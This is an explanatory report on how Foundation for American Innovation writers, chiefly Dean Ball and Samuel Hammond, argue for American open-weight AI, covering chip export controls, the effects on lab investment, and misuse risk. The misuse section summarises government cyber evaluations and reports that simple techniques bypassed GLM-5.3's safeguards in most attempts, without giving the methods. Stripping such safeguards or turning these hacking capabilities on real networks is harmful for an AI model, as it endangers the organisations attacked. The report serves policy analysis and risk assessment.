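# The Foundation for American Innovation on open-source and open-weight AI

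## What is the Foundation for American Innovation, and who speaks for it on open models?

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a Washington, DC, think tank on the political right that works mainly on technology policy. Since at least 2024, people affiliated with it have argued that the United States needs strong AI models that anyone can download and run. Their arguments reached well beyond the usual think-tank readership, partly because one of them, Dean Ball, helped draft the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy of July 2025. Ball now works for OpenAI. FAI takes no official view on open models, so it matters who made each argument and where they worked at the time.

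### Open-weight, open-source and closed models

An AI model like those behind chatbots is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer produces them through training, which is the expensive part. Anyone with the weights, a fairly short program and a suitable computer can then run the model without the developer's help.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) lists several, including Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

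Open-source AI is a stricter term than open weights, though many people in Washington use it loosely to mean the same thing. The Open Source Initiative and *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) both describe it as AI released on terms that let users use, study, modify and share it. Studying a model properly takes more than its weights, so the Initiative's formal definition also requires the code and information about the training data, which few developers release. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the data recipe the definition requires. Mozilla does point to Apertus, a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

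Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a closed model, which means Anthropic keeps the weights private and customers send text to a server and get text back. Somebody who has Kimi's weights can instead run the model on their own machines, so the developer never sees what they ask. They can keep the same version for years, train it further on their own data, or examine its internal workings. They can also remove its safeguards, such as trained refusals of dangerous requests, and Hedlin says this is often easy. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but others need specialized equipment. Some closed developers let customers do a little extra training, but on the developer's terms, and the developer can still log requests, close an account or retire the model.

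A developer cannot take back published weights, because every download is a complete working copy. Suppose a company learns after release that its model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. If the model is closed, the company can change the filters on its servers for every customer at once. If the weights are public, it can take down the download page and publish a corrected version, but the old copies still work, other people can repost them, and anyone who wants the old behavior has no reason to update. A license can forbid misuse, but enforcing it requires finding the user first. The same permanence appeals to businesses that worry about losing access to a supplier's model.

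### From Lincoln Network to FAI

The Foundation for American Innovation started in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, or Lincoln Network, according to its *About* page. It began by hosting events for people from Washington and the technology industry, which *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* (Graves and Johnson, 2023) calls "two worlds that often misunderstand each other." Graves and Johnson announced the new name on April 25, 2023, explaining that the group had outgrown the word "network" because it now had its own policy researchers and a team building software. Zach Graves had replaced Garrett Johnson, a co-founder, as executive director the year before. Johnson was still chairman of the board when the name changed, but Laurent Crenshaw has since taken that post.

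FAI's revenue grew from just over $500,000 in its first operating year to $5 million in 2024. It then rose to around $20 million in 2025, according to preliminary, unaudited figures in the Foundation for American Innovation's *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). At the start of 2026, it had more than 30 full-time employees and 27 non-resident fellows, who typically hold a main job elsewhere. AI is one of its four largest programs by funding, along with technology and telecommunications, American governance, and energy and infrastructure.

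The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is part of what people call the "tech right," conservatives who are enthusiastic about technology and often close to Silicon Valley. Its *Quarterly Update, Q3 2025* (2025) recommended to supporters a "suitably titled" *Inc.* magazine profile, "Meet the Rave-Throwing Think Tank Shaping the Tech Right." FAI also runs a fellowship on AI for conservative policy staff. The Revolving Door Project, a critic of the group, calls FAI a right-wing think tank in its profile *Dean Ball* and says FAI took part in the AI working group of Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's blueprint for a second Trump term.

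The same watchdog has identified former FAI people in the administration, several of whom hold posts related to AI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used to sit on FAI's board. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who used to direct FAI's AI policy team, is a senior advisor at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. So FAI's writers have had unusually good access to the officials they hope to persuade, though we can't infer from that access alone whose idea a given policy was.

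### A think tank without a house view

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) has an Open Voice Policy, which lets staff form their own opinions, back particular proposals, speak to reporters and contradict one another in public, provided they stay within the group's mission and values. As a result, FAI says it "generally does not take positions as an institution." FAI's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2025* (2025) tied the policy to growth, saying that more staff meant a broader range of views and that FAI was content for staff to argue.

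If this is accurate, it is usually a mistake to write "FAI believes" about open models. A post on FAI's website represents the views of the people who signed it, not necessarily those of colleagues who have written nothing on the subject.

The policy has limits, though. FAI decides whom to hire, and the requirement to stay within its mission rules some views out. Its newsletters also cover the whole staff's work and describe policy changes as progress when they match what any staff member wanted. FAI's mid-2026 letter to supporters, for example, presented CAISI's new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as delivering what Ball had urged. The same letter reported that a research fellow, Daniel King, had given technical help on a bill against unauthorized distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. This suggests that FAI generally leans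 pro-technology, is worried about China and is wary of mandatory licensing, but that leaves plenty of room for disagreement about how open American models should be.

FAI also has a sister organization, FAI Action, a separate legal entity that launched in March 2026 to do lobbying and legislative advocacy on energy and AI policy. Lobbyists have to back or oppose particular bills, so FAI Action may eventually give outsiders clearer positions to cite than the think tank does.

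### The people

Five people matter most for the debate over open models. Their titles have changed often, so it is easy to misstate the title one of them held when an article was published.

Zach Graves runs the organization. He was executive director in August 2025 and president and chief executive by June 2026. Before FAI, he directed the technology program at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, according to his National Security Institute biography.

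Samuel Hammond is FAI's director of AI policy and chief economist. He joined as senior economist when the group was still called Lincoln Network, and became chief economist between December 2024 and spring 2025. His background is in economics and social policy, and he previously worked at the Niskanen Center and as an economist for the Canadian government, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* (2026) page. In January 2025 he wrote FAI's post on the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which drew a lesson about export controls.

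Joshua Levine and Luke Hogg work on competition, online speech and the structure of the internet, and they often write together. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Levine went from research fellow to director of technology and statecraft, and Hogg went from director of technology policy to senior fellow. Levine came to FAI from the American Action Forum, where he covered competition in digital markets, data privacy and AI. Hogg's interest in openness extends beyond AI. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Luke Hogg* page, he studies how public policy can bring about a more open internet and strengthen national security.

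Dean Ball is the best known of the five and the hardest to place. He writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, and his early jobs included spells at the Hoover Institution and the Manhattan Institute. Since 2024 he has moved in and out of FAI:

| Dates | Main post | Tie to FAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to April 2025 | Research fellow, Mercatus Center, George Mason University | Non-resident senior fellow from about the third quarter of 2024 |
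| Mid-April to August 11, 2025 | Senior policy advisor, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | FAI described his return in August as rejoining |
| August 11, 2025 to early July 2026 | Senior fellow, FAI | Main post |
| From July 6, 2026 | Head of Strategic Futures, OpenAI | Non-resident senior fellow |

The first row causes the most confusion because Ball had two affiliations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update, Q3 2024* (2024) welcomed him as a non-resident senior fellow but listed his job as research fellow at Mercatus, and FedScoop also named Mercatus as his employer when he entered the White House the following April. In November 2024, Ball and Keegan McBride, another non-resident fellow at FAI, published an article on winning the open-source AI race. Just Security's *Dean W. Ball* author page introduced him as a Mercatus fellow, so it is hard to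 call the article FAI's work. His months in government are clearer. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* reported that he announced both moves on August 11, less than three weeks after the Action Plan came out.

Dean Ball kept his tie to FAI when he joined OpenAI. Graves and Bodach (2026) announced the move on June 18 in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, saying he would stay on as a non-resident senior fellow and calling the move "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit." He still held the OpenAI post in late October, when The Harvard Crimson (2026) covered one of his lectures in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*.

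Ball leads a new team at OpenAI that works on the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance and reports to Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Axios, in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026), described Ball as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government, and Kwon told the outlet that "we won't always agree on everything." That may well be true, but anything Ball has written about open models since July 6, 2026 comes from an executive at a company that makes its money mainly from closed ones. That conflict of interest does not apply to his earlier writing.

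### Who pays for it

FAI's published list of supporters includes companies with a financial stake in the debate over open models. Among them are Meta and Microsoft, as well as Mozilla, which campaigns for openness in AI, and Reflection AI, an American startup that builds open-weight models. The list also includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

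A public letter in July 2026 roughly indicates where these companies stand on open-weight AI. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, reported that 25 organizations, including Microsoft and Meta, had signed the letter defending it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not. A company can decline to sign the letter without opposing it, and several of these companies have interests on both sides. FAI has taken support from signatories and from the most prominent companies that did not sign. Its list of supporters does not name Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, but the list ends with "various others."

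The philanthropic donors are mixed too. They include conservative funders such as the Sarah Scaife and Bradley foundations, as well as the Hewlett and Packard foundations. Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund also donate, and both give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI. Many people in that field worry about releasing the weights of very capable models.

Industry and venture capital supplied 31 percent of FAI's funding in 2025, or roughly $6 million of about $20 million in revenue. That is more than the $5 million FAI took in from all sources the year before. The donor list gives no amounts or dates, and it combines corporate donors with event sponsors, so a company on it might have funded a research program or paid for a table at the annual gala. The list cannot show that any donor changed what Hammond or Ball wrote, and its range of names makes it hard to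 argue that one camp bought FAI's writers.

A subtler bias is harder to rule out, because nearly all of these companies gain if Washington treats the growth of the American AI industry as a national priority, whatever they think of open weights. The companies that make most of the leading open-weight models also have an obvious stake, but they cannot donate because FAI refuses gifts from any entity with substantial ties to China.

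## Why do FAI writers want strong American open models?

The clearest case for American open models on FAI's website is an essay Dean Ball wrote in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1. r1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering, and it competed with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published the weights, along with smaller versions, one of which could run on an iPhone.

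The Foundation for American Innovation's *Open-Source AI and the Future* (2025) reproduces only the opening of the essay, dated January 23, and sends readers to Ball's newsletter for the rest. Ball was then a non-resident fellow at FAI.

### Ball's argument after DeepSeek

In the full version, Hyperdimensional's *Open-Source AI and the Future*, Ball reasons roughly as follows:

1. Open models are going to stay relevant whatever Washington does. Ball thinks a ban is neither desirable nor possible.
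2. Many valuable uses of AI need weights that people can run themselves. Ball imagines a smoke detector that checks the security cameras and calls 911, and no appliance maker wants to train its own model for that. A developing country's government may be unwilling, or legally unable, to send its police data to a foreign company.
3. Countries whose companies build the most widely used systems gain influence. An AI school system for a poor country would reflect the values of the people who built it as well as those who deployed it.
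4. The United States was probably losing in open models. Only Meta had a chance of supplying them, and DeepSeek had shown how quickly rivals could catch up with the best American systems.
5. Washington should therefore consider ways to encourage more releases. It could start with the legal risks that, Ball guesses, help keep OpenAI and Anthropic from publishing their older models.

The case for running models locally is the strongest part of this argument. The claim that open models give their country of origin influence abroad is harder to establish, because the freedom that makes open weights attractive also lets another country's school system retrain a model it dislikes. That country would still depend on the original developer for the next version, which gives the developer some leverage, but less than a company has over customers who rent a closed model.

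Ball did not think r1 itself was a great surprise. A week later, Ball (2025) wrote in *Novus Ordo Seclorum* that DeepSeek's efficiency gains were about on trend, and that he had predicted in September 2024 that a Chinese lab would replicate o1 within months. If he was right, any American lead in AI will probably be short, which makes it riskier to rely on having the best closed models.

### What developers build on

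Ball wrote that local models "needn't be the best models to be useful," since a device could pass hard problems to a larger model in the cloud. His essay doesn't depend on the assumption, which supporters of American open models often make, that developers build on whichever open model is best. This matters for policy because an American model that only needs to be cheap and good enough costs far less to produce than one that has to beat every Chinese rival.

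Chinese developers lead on every common measure of open-model adoption, though the measures track different things. Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, according to a Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Downloads are a weak guide to use, since an automated system can download the same file thousands of times, or a user can download it once and run it for years.

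Fine-tuned models, which are made by training an existing model further, come closer to what "building on" means. In the same Stanford analysis, Chinese models were the base for 63 percent of new fine-tuned models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* cites a count from the ATOM report in which Qwen alone rose from 1 percent of new fine-tunes and adaptations in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Neither count adjusts for usage, so a student's experiment counts as much as a product with a million users.

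The best evidence on actual use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026 the top five models by weekly tokens (the word fragments that models process) were all Chinese and all open-weight. But OpenRouter attracts people who compare models, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone running a model on their own machines.

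Those five models came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, published in the same period, Nathan Lambert, who previously worked on open models at the research institute Ai2, ranked the eight labs with the strongest models. Only Z.ai appears on both lists. Price is a likely reason. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine work.

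Companies making specialized products seem to care more about quality. Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won't Stop China* (2026) reported that the legal startup Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the coding company Cursor built Composer 2 on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, and the American lab Thinking Machines used K2.5's outputs in training its own open model, Inkling. So the assumption about quality looks about half right. An American developer hoping to displace Qwen would need small, cheap models for everyday work and a very strong one for companies like Harvey.

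### Can Washington share models and withhold chips?

Several FAI writers who want American AI to spread also want to keep American chips out of China. In April 2025 the dispute was about Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US export controls so that it could be sold in China. It was well suited to running models for large numbers of users. Hausenloy (2025), in *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, quoted Samuel Hammond, then FAI's chief economist, who called the administration's decision to keep allowing sales "a betrayal of Trump's own stated policy."

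Hammond started from four ingredients of AI leadership: algorithms, data, energy and hardware. He thought China was roughly level with the United States on algorithms, level or perhaps ahead on data, and adding power generation faster than the United States could. That left hardware as the American advantage.

David Cowan, a doctoral candidate in history at Cambridge and a non-resident fellow at FAI, was harsher about Nvidia. His September 2025 Compact article, *Nvidia Is a National Security Risk*, argued that DeepSeek could not have launched r1 without Nvidia chips and that limited access to them had since delayed its next model. He wanted Trump to ban H20 exports and extend controls to Chinese companies that rent chips remotely in places like Singapore. As evidence of smuggling, he cited the rise in Nvidia's Singapore revenue from $2.3 billion in 2023 to $23.7 billion in 2025. That rise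 is suspicious, but we can't tell from sales figures alone how many of the chips reached China.

Support for open models is compatible with support for chip controls. Copying a model costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from its developer, whereas a chip sent to China can't be used in the United States. The United States could publish a model for the world to use and still have more of the chips needed to train the next one and serve it to customers. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* said that Chinese labs can copy some of a model's abilities by distillation but need computing power for the rest of the training.

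In practice the two policies conflict. Ball suggested in July 2026 that China's open-weight strategy was partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls." A lab with too few chips to serve paying customers can still win users by letting other companies host its model. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run short of computing capacity, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. But Ball gave this explanation only modest weight and attributed most of Beijing's tolerance of open releases to a failure to grasp how powerful AI will become. Lambert instead thinks Chinese labs originally opened their models to get adoption, attention and feedback.

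Ball's argument about influence raises a problem when applied to chips. If America gains when the world builds on its models, it presumably also gains when the world builds on its hardware, which is close to Nvidia's case for selling to China. Ball acknowledged this problem when he testified to Congress in November 2025 as a senior fellow at FAI. In *Export Control Loopholes*, Ball (2025) warned that chip controls could cause Nvidia and AMD to lose the worldwide base of developers that supports their lead. His firmest recommendation concerned the machines that make chips. American toolmakers could not sell many of these to China while a Japanese competitor could sell equivalents, so he wanted allies to match the US rules and Washington to extend its controls to foreign-made tools if diplomacy failed.

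Both sides of the chip debate can cite K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports an allegation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. Stout sees chip controls as "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese firms toward domestic suppliers. But if the allegation is true, one of China's best labs still wanted American chips enough to go through another country to use them, which supports Hammond's view that the chips are important and Cowan's call to close the remote-access loophole.

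### Kimi K3 and cheaper AI

The usual economic case for open models is that they stop a few closed labs from setting prices and deciding who gets access. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open model, so hosts have to compete with one another and with the closed labs. Microsoft (2026) published the July industry letter on open weights, whose signatories argued that open models can strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership.

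K3 was a good test of this because it was open and close to the best closed models. Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses an estimated 50 billion of them for each token. It ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. It beat both in blind tests of web design code, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. Ball estimated from coding sessions that K3 matched the best public models of early 2026.

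The effect on prices was smaller than the excitement suggested. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that seven providers were offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, and most charged the same prices as Moonshot. K3's license may be one reason, because larger companies that sell access to models must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. K3 also uses a lot of tokens. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3*, a review of the model, one tester found that it cost more than Fable to run on a set of word puzzles.

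Prices vary widely across open models. Tunguz, a venture investor, calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open model was about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper. Small models also make it easier to spread control. Running the most capable version of K3 takes Nvidia hardware worth several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026), so most users will rent it. They can choose which provider to rent it from, which customers of a closed model often can't do.

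### Ball's case that open models slow AI down

On July 17, the day after K3's launch, Ball posted that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and that he was surprised "accelerationists," people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so excited about them. He had joined OpenAI eleven days earlier, but Mowshowitz, who reproduced the post in full, thought it was entirely consistent with what Ball had said in public and private before taking the job.

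Ball asserts that open models "deter further AI capex," meaning capital spending on things like chips and data centers, but doesn't explain why. Lambert supplied most of the explanation. A closed lab spends heavily on training before it earns anything, and it recovers the money by charging customers more than the model costs to run. Once an open model of similar quality appears, customers can use it for a price close to its running cost, so the lab has to cut its margin. It then has less profit to put into the next model. Investors also expect lower profits and offer less in the next funding round. With less to spend, the lab builds more slowly.

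Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab spends $10 billion training a model, sells it for 18 months, and earns $12 billion a year from it after running costs.

| What happens | Earned over 18 months | Result after training cost |
|---|---|---|
| No open model catches up | $18 billion | $8 billion gain |
| An open model matches it after 6 months and the margin falls to zero | $6 billion | $4 billion loss |
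| An open model matches it after 6 months and the lab keeps half its margin | $12 billion | $2 billion gain |

An investor who expects the $4 billion loss won't fund the model, but one who expects the lab to keep half its margin might. So the argument depends on how soon open models catch up and how much extra customers will still pay for a closed one. The calculation also holds demand fixed, and cheaper AI might bring in new customers and make up for some of the lost margin.

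Ball also argued that if open models dominate and companies can't earn back the cost of training, the government may end up paying for it and providing AI as "digital public infrastructure," which he called "full AI communism." He said that while he was in the White House, many self-described accelerationists lobbied him for a federally funded data center costing at least $10 billion, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away.

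Ball then guessed that Trump administration officials would come to see regulatory risk as their best strategy against Chinese open models, with agencies issuing vague warnings that "needn't be that well justified." He presented this as a prediction, concluding, "I'd assume they will do some version of this." Responding to the backlash, he said that he tries to describe reality as he sees it, even when it doesn't suit his preferences. Still, "best strategy" was an unfortunate phrase for an OpenAI executive to use about scaring customers away from a competitor.

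### The replies

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and now co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, denounced Ball's comments, according to Newcomer's *High Stakes Battle Over China Policy*. Sacks wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition," as quoted in Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*. Will Manidis, a technology entrepreneur, similarly read Ball's post as a call to clear a cheaper competitor out of the American market. Mowshowitz thought both men had mistaken Ball's forecast for a request.

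Neither complaint refutes the point about investment, since Ball could have a conflict of interest and still be right. OpenAI's public position was also less hostile than Sacks suggested. The company signed the industry letter defending open weights after the first signatories, as Willison (2026) recorded on August 2 in *Open letters about AI development*.

Lambert rejected the comparison with communism but agreed with Ball that strong open models will slow investment at the leading labs. He considers this good for society because cheaper models help AI spread through the economy, no single company ends up controlling it, and everyone gets more time to deal with the problems that new capabilities bring. He also expects the slowdown to be modest, with OpenAI and Anthropic remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

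Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law and Economics, a think tank, attacked that comparison at more length. Private companies fund plenty of software that anyone can use for free. Linux, a free operating system, became the foundation for Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from the products around it. Stout argued that free substitutes pose little threat to the closed labs if customers keep paying for the best models, and that if customers leave, those models weren't worth the premium.

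This is a good answer to the claim that open models lead to state provision. Nvidia, for example, is expanding its Nemotron family of open models in the hope of selling more chips, so a private company can have a commercial reason to give models away. It is a weaker answer on investment. Ball was worried about Stout's second possibility, in which customers leave, and that would still reduce investment even if it counts as competition. Mowshowitz accepted that big companies often pay for open software, but he doubted that this could support AI spending at its current level. Nobody in the exchange gave figures for how much margin closed labs lose when a strong open model comes out, so the size of the effect remains a guess.

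These replies all came from outside FAI, and Ball's post does not commit Hammond or anyone else there to his view. Ball said he stood by his earlier writing in favor of American open models, including his 2024 claim that the United States would almost certainly need to lead in them to set global standards. The two positions are compatible if American labs release models only after recovering most of what they spent on them. Ball proposed roughly this in January 2025, when he asked why OpenAI and Anthropic didn't release their older models. But K3 was nearly as good as their newest models, so Harvey would have little reason to choose an older American one, though it might still be good enough for a smoke detector.

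## How do FAI writers answer the worry about misuse?

An open model good enough for Harvey to build a product on is also available to criminals. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described this worry in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* According to AISI, an open-weight model that is good at hacking creates a lasting risk of misuse because users can remove its safeguards, no one monitors how it is used, and its release can't be undone.

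### Marginal risk and the debates of 2024

Most of the argument depends on marginal risk, the harm that releasing a model's weights adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and existing tools. Publishing the weights of a chatbot that only repeats what is in library books adds almost no risk, but the added risk is greater if the model does skilled work that the user couldn't otherwise have done or paid for.

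The federal government adopted this test in 2024. In his executive order on AI, President Biden had told the Commerce Department to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration took public comments early that year and reported in July. It concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government watch for rising risks and be ready to act.

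California's legislature went further the same year and passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to adopt safety plans, and would have exposed them to lawsuits if they failed to comply and a catastrophe followed. Critics worried that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with modified copies of open models. Ball opposed the bill in his newsletter, speaking for himself and not for FAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

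Marginal risk is an awkward guide to policy because it depends on what is already available. Once a Chinese lab publishes a model that can break into company networks, an American lab can publish an equally capable one and add very little risk. That strengthens the case for American open models. But many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even though each developer passes the marginal-risk test.

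### Hammond on watching the labs

Samuel Hammond, FAI's senior economist, addressed misuse in his 2024 *Ninety-five Theses on AI*. He was skeptical of most AI regulation but made an exception for the few labs training the largest models. The government could identify them, at least temporarily, by how much computing power they used, an approach he called "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets." He thought mandatory safety tests and disclosures for training runs costing over $100 million would add too little expense to keep competitors out.

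Hammond considered the fight over open source mostly a distraction. He expected the most dangerous models to be so expensive that only large companies could build them at first, and he saw little point in restricting capabilities that were cheap or widely available. Restrictions might also slow the spread of defensive tools. But he didn't think labs should release everything. He predicted that within two years frontier models would be so capable that many supporters of open source would agree some were too dangerous to publish.

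He also expected the gap between closed and open models to grow. His case for oversight depends heavily on this forecast, because overseeing a few American labs is much more useful if nobody else can offer the same capabilities for years.

Ball preferred voluntary oversight. In mid-2026, the Foundation for American Innovation said he wanted the government to test frontier models for catastrophic cyber and biological capabilities under agreements with the labs, without creating a mandatory "FDA for AI."

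### Ball on the Chinese military's use of Llama

In 2024, Ball argued that people were exaggerating the harm. He was responding, in the Hyperdimensional essay *On Civilizational Triumph*, to reports that Chinese military researchers had used Meta's Llama. He wrote the essay late that year, while his main job was still at Mercatus.

The researchers had fine-tuned a small version of the first Llama on public documents about military affairs, after which it could answer requests like "describe the US Army Research Laboratory." Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a foreign policy think tank, treated this as a serious military use of an American model. Ball thought it was trivial. The Llama model ranked last, at 155th, on a popular leaderboard, while the best Chinese model ranked sixth, so the Chinese military had good alternatives.

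This is a marginal-risk argument, and I would call it decisive for that case if the rankings were even roughly right.

Ball also argued that Chinese weapons almost certainly depend on programming languages and open-source software that Americans gave away, but that the United States still gained enormously by setting the world's standards.

The argument is less reassuring about criminals. Unlike the Chinese military, a ransomware gang can't train its own models, so a release may give it new capabilities. Ball also limited his claim to the models available at the time. He wrote that frontier AI might eventually be too dangerous to open source, but that "we're not there yet."

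### How far behind are open models?

AISI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. It also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

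Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI also found the two models comparable in its own assessment. On the network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI gives that result less weight because it ran fewer simulations of this kind, and because poor long-term planning as well as weak hacking skills can stall a model.

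The two governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, next examined Kimi K3 together just before Moonshot released the weights, and published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 was close to the best closed models on general tests but well behind them at hacking. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, it scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run an attacker's code on the target, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved in about 20 of the 41 cases.

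On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The first model to do that was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. K3, which is downloadable, did it less than four months later. The simulation has no active defenders and includes a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered.

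Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was good enough at hacking that the company delayed releasing its weights by two weeks in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Testers disagree about how good it is. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compared it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which implies a lag of about five months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry put it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

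| Open model | Test | Closed model for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 | First full completion of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, but less reliable | Just under 4 months |
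| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Open models are also cheaper to use for attacks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker on a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro.

The evidence on safeguards supports the worry about misuse. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint evaluation. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

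Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot took a different approach and removed hacking data before releasing the weights. A model that never learned a skill has no hidden ability to unlock, although somebody could teach it that skill later. Moonshot's restraint and Z.ai's delay roughly match what Hammond predicted in 2024, since both companies are committed to open releases but decided that some hacking ability called for caution.

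### What four to seven months buys

Suppose a new hacking ability first appears in a closed model in January. On AISI's estimate, a model with similar ability that anyone can download will appear between May and August. If the closed lab restricts access in the meantime, defenders can use the ability first.

Frontier models improve a lot during the lag. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, when the best closed model can handle a ten-hour task, the best open model can handle one of about three and a half to five and a half hours. Open models will reach the ten-hour level within months.

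The capabilities that open models will catch up to are becoming more serious. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had beaten a simulated network with stronger security and no planted way in, on every completed run. If the lag holds, an open model will be able to do this by about July 2027.

Defenders can find and fix some software flaws in this window. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview helped them find more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Similar attempts on Chrome failed. They recommend keeping fixes private until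 they are ready and shipping them faster. A browser maker can do this in weeks, but a hospital with old equipment may need years.

So far, the damage seems smaller than the most alarming forecasts implied. In early autumn, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A rush of critical flaws and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack, and that overworked security teams were still managing to respond.

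### An open model on defense

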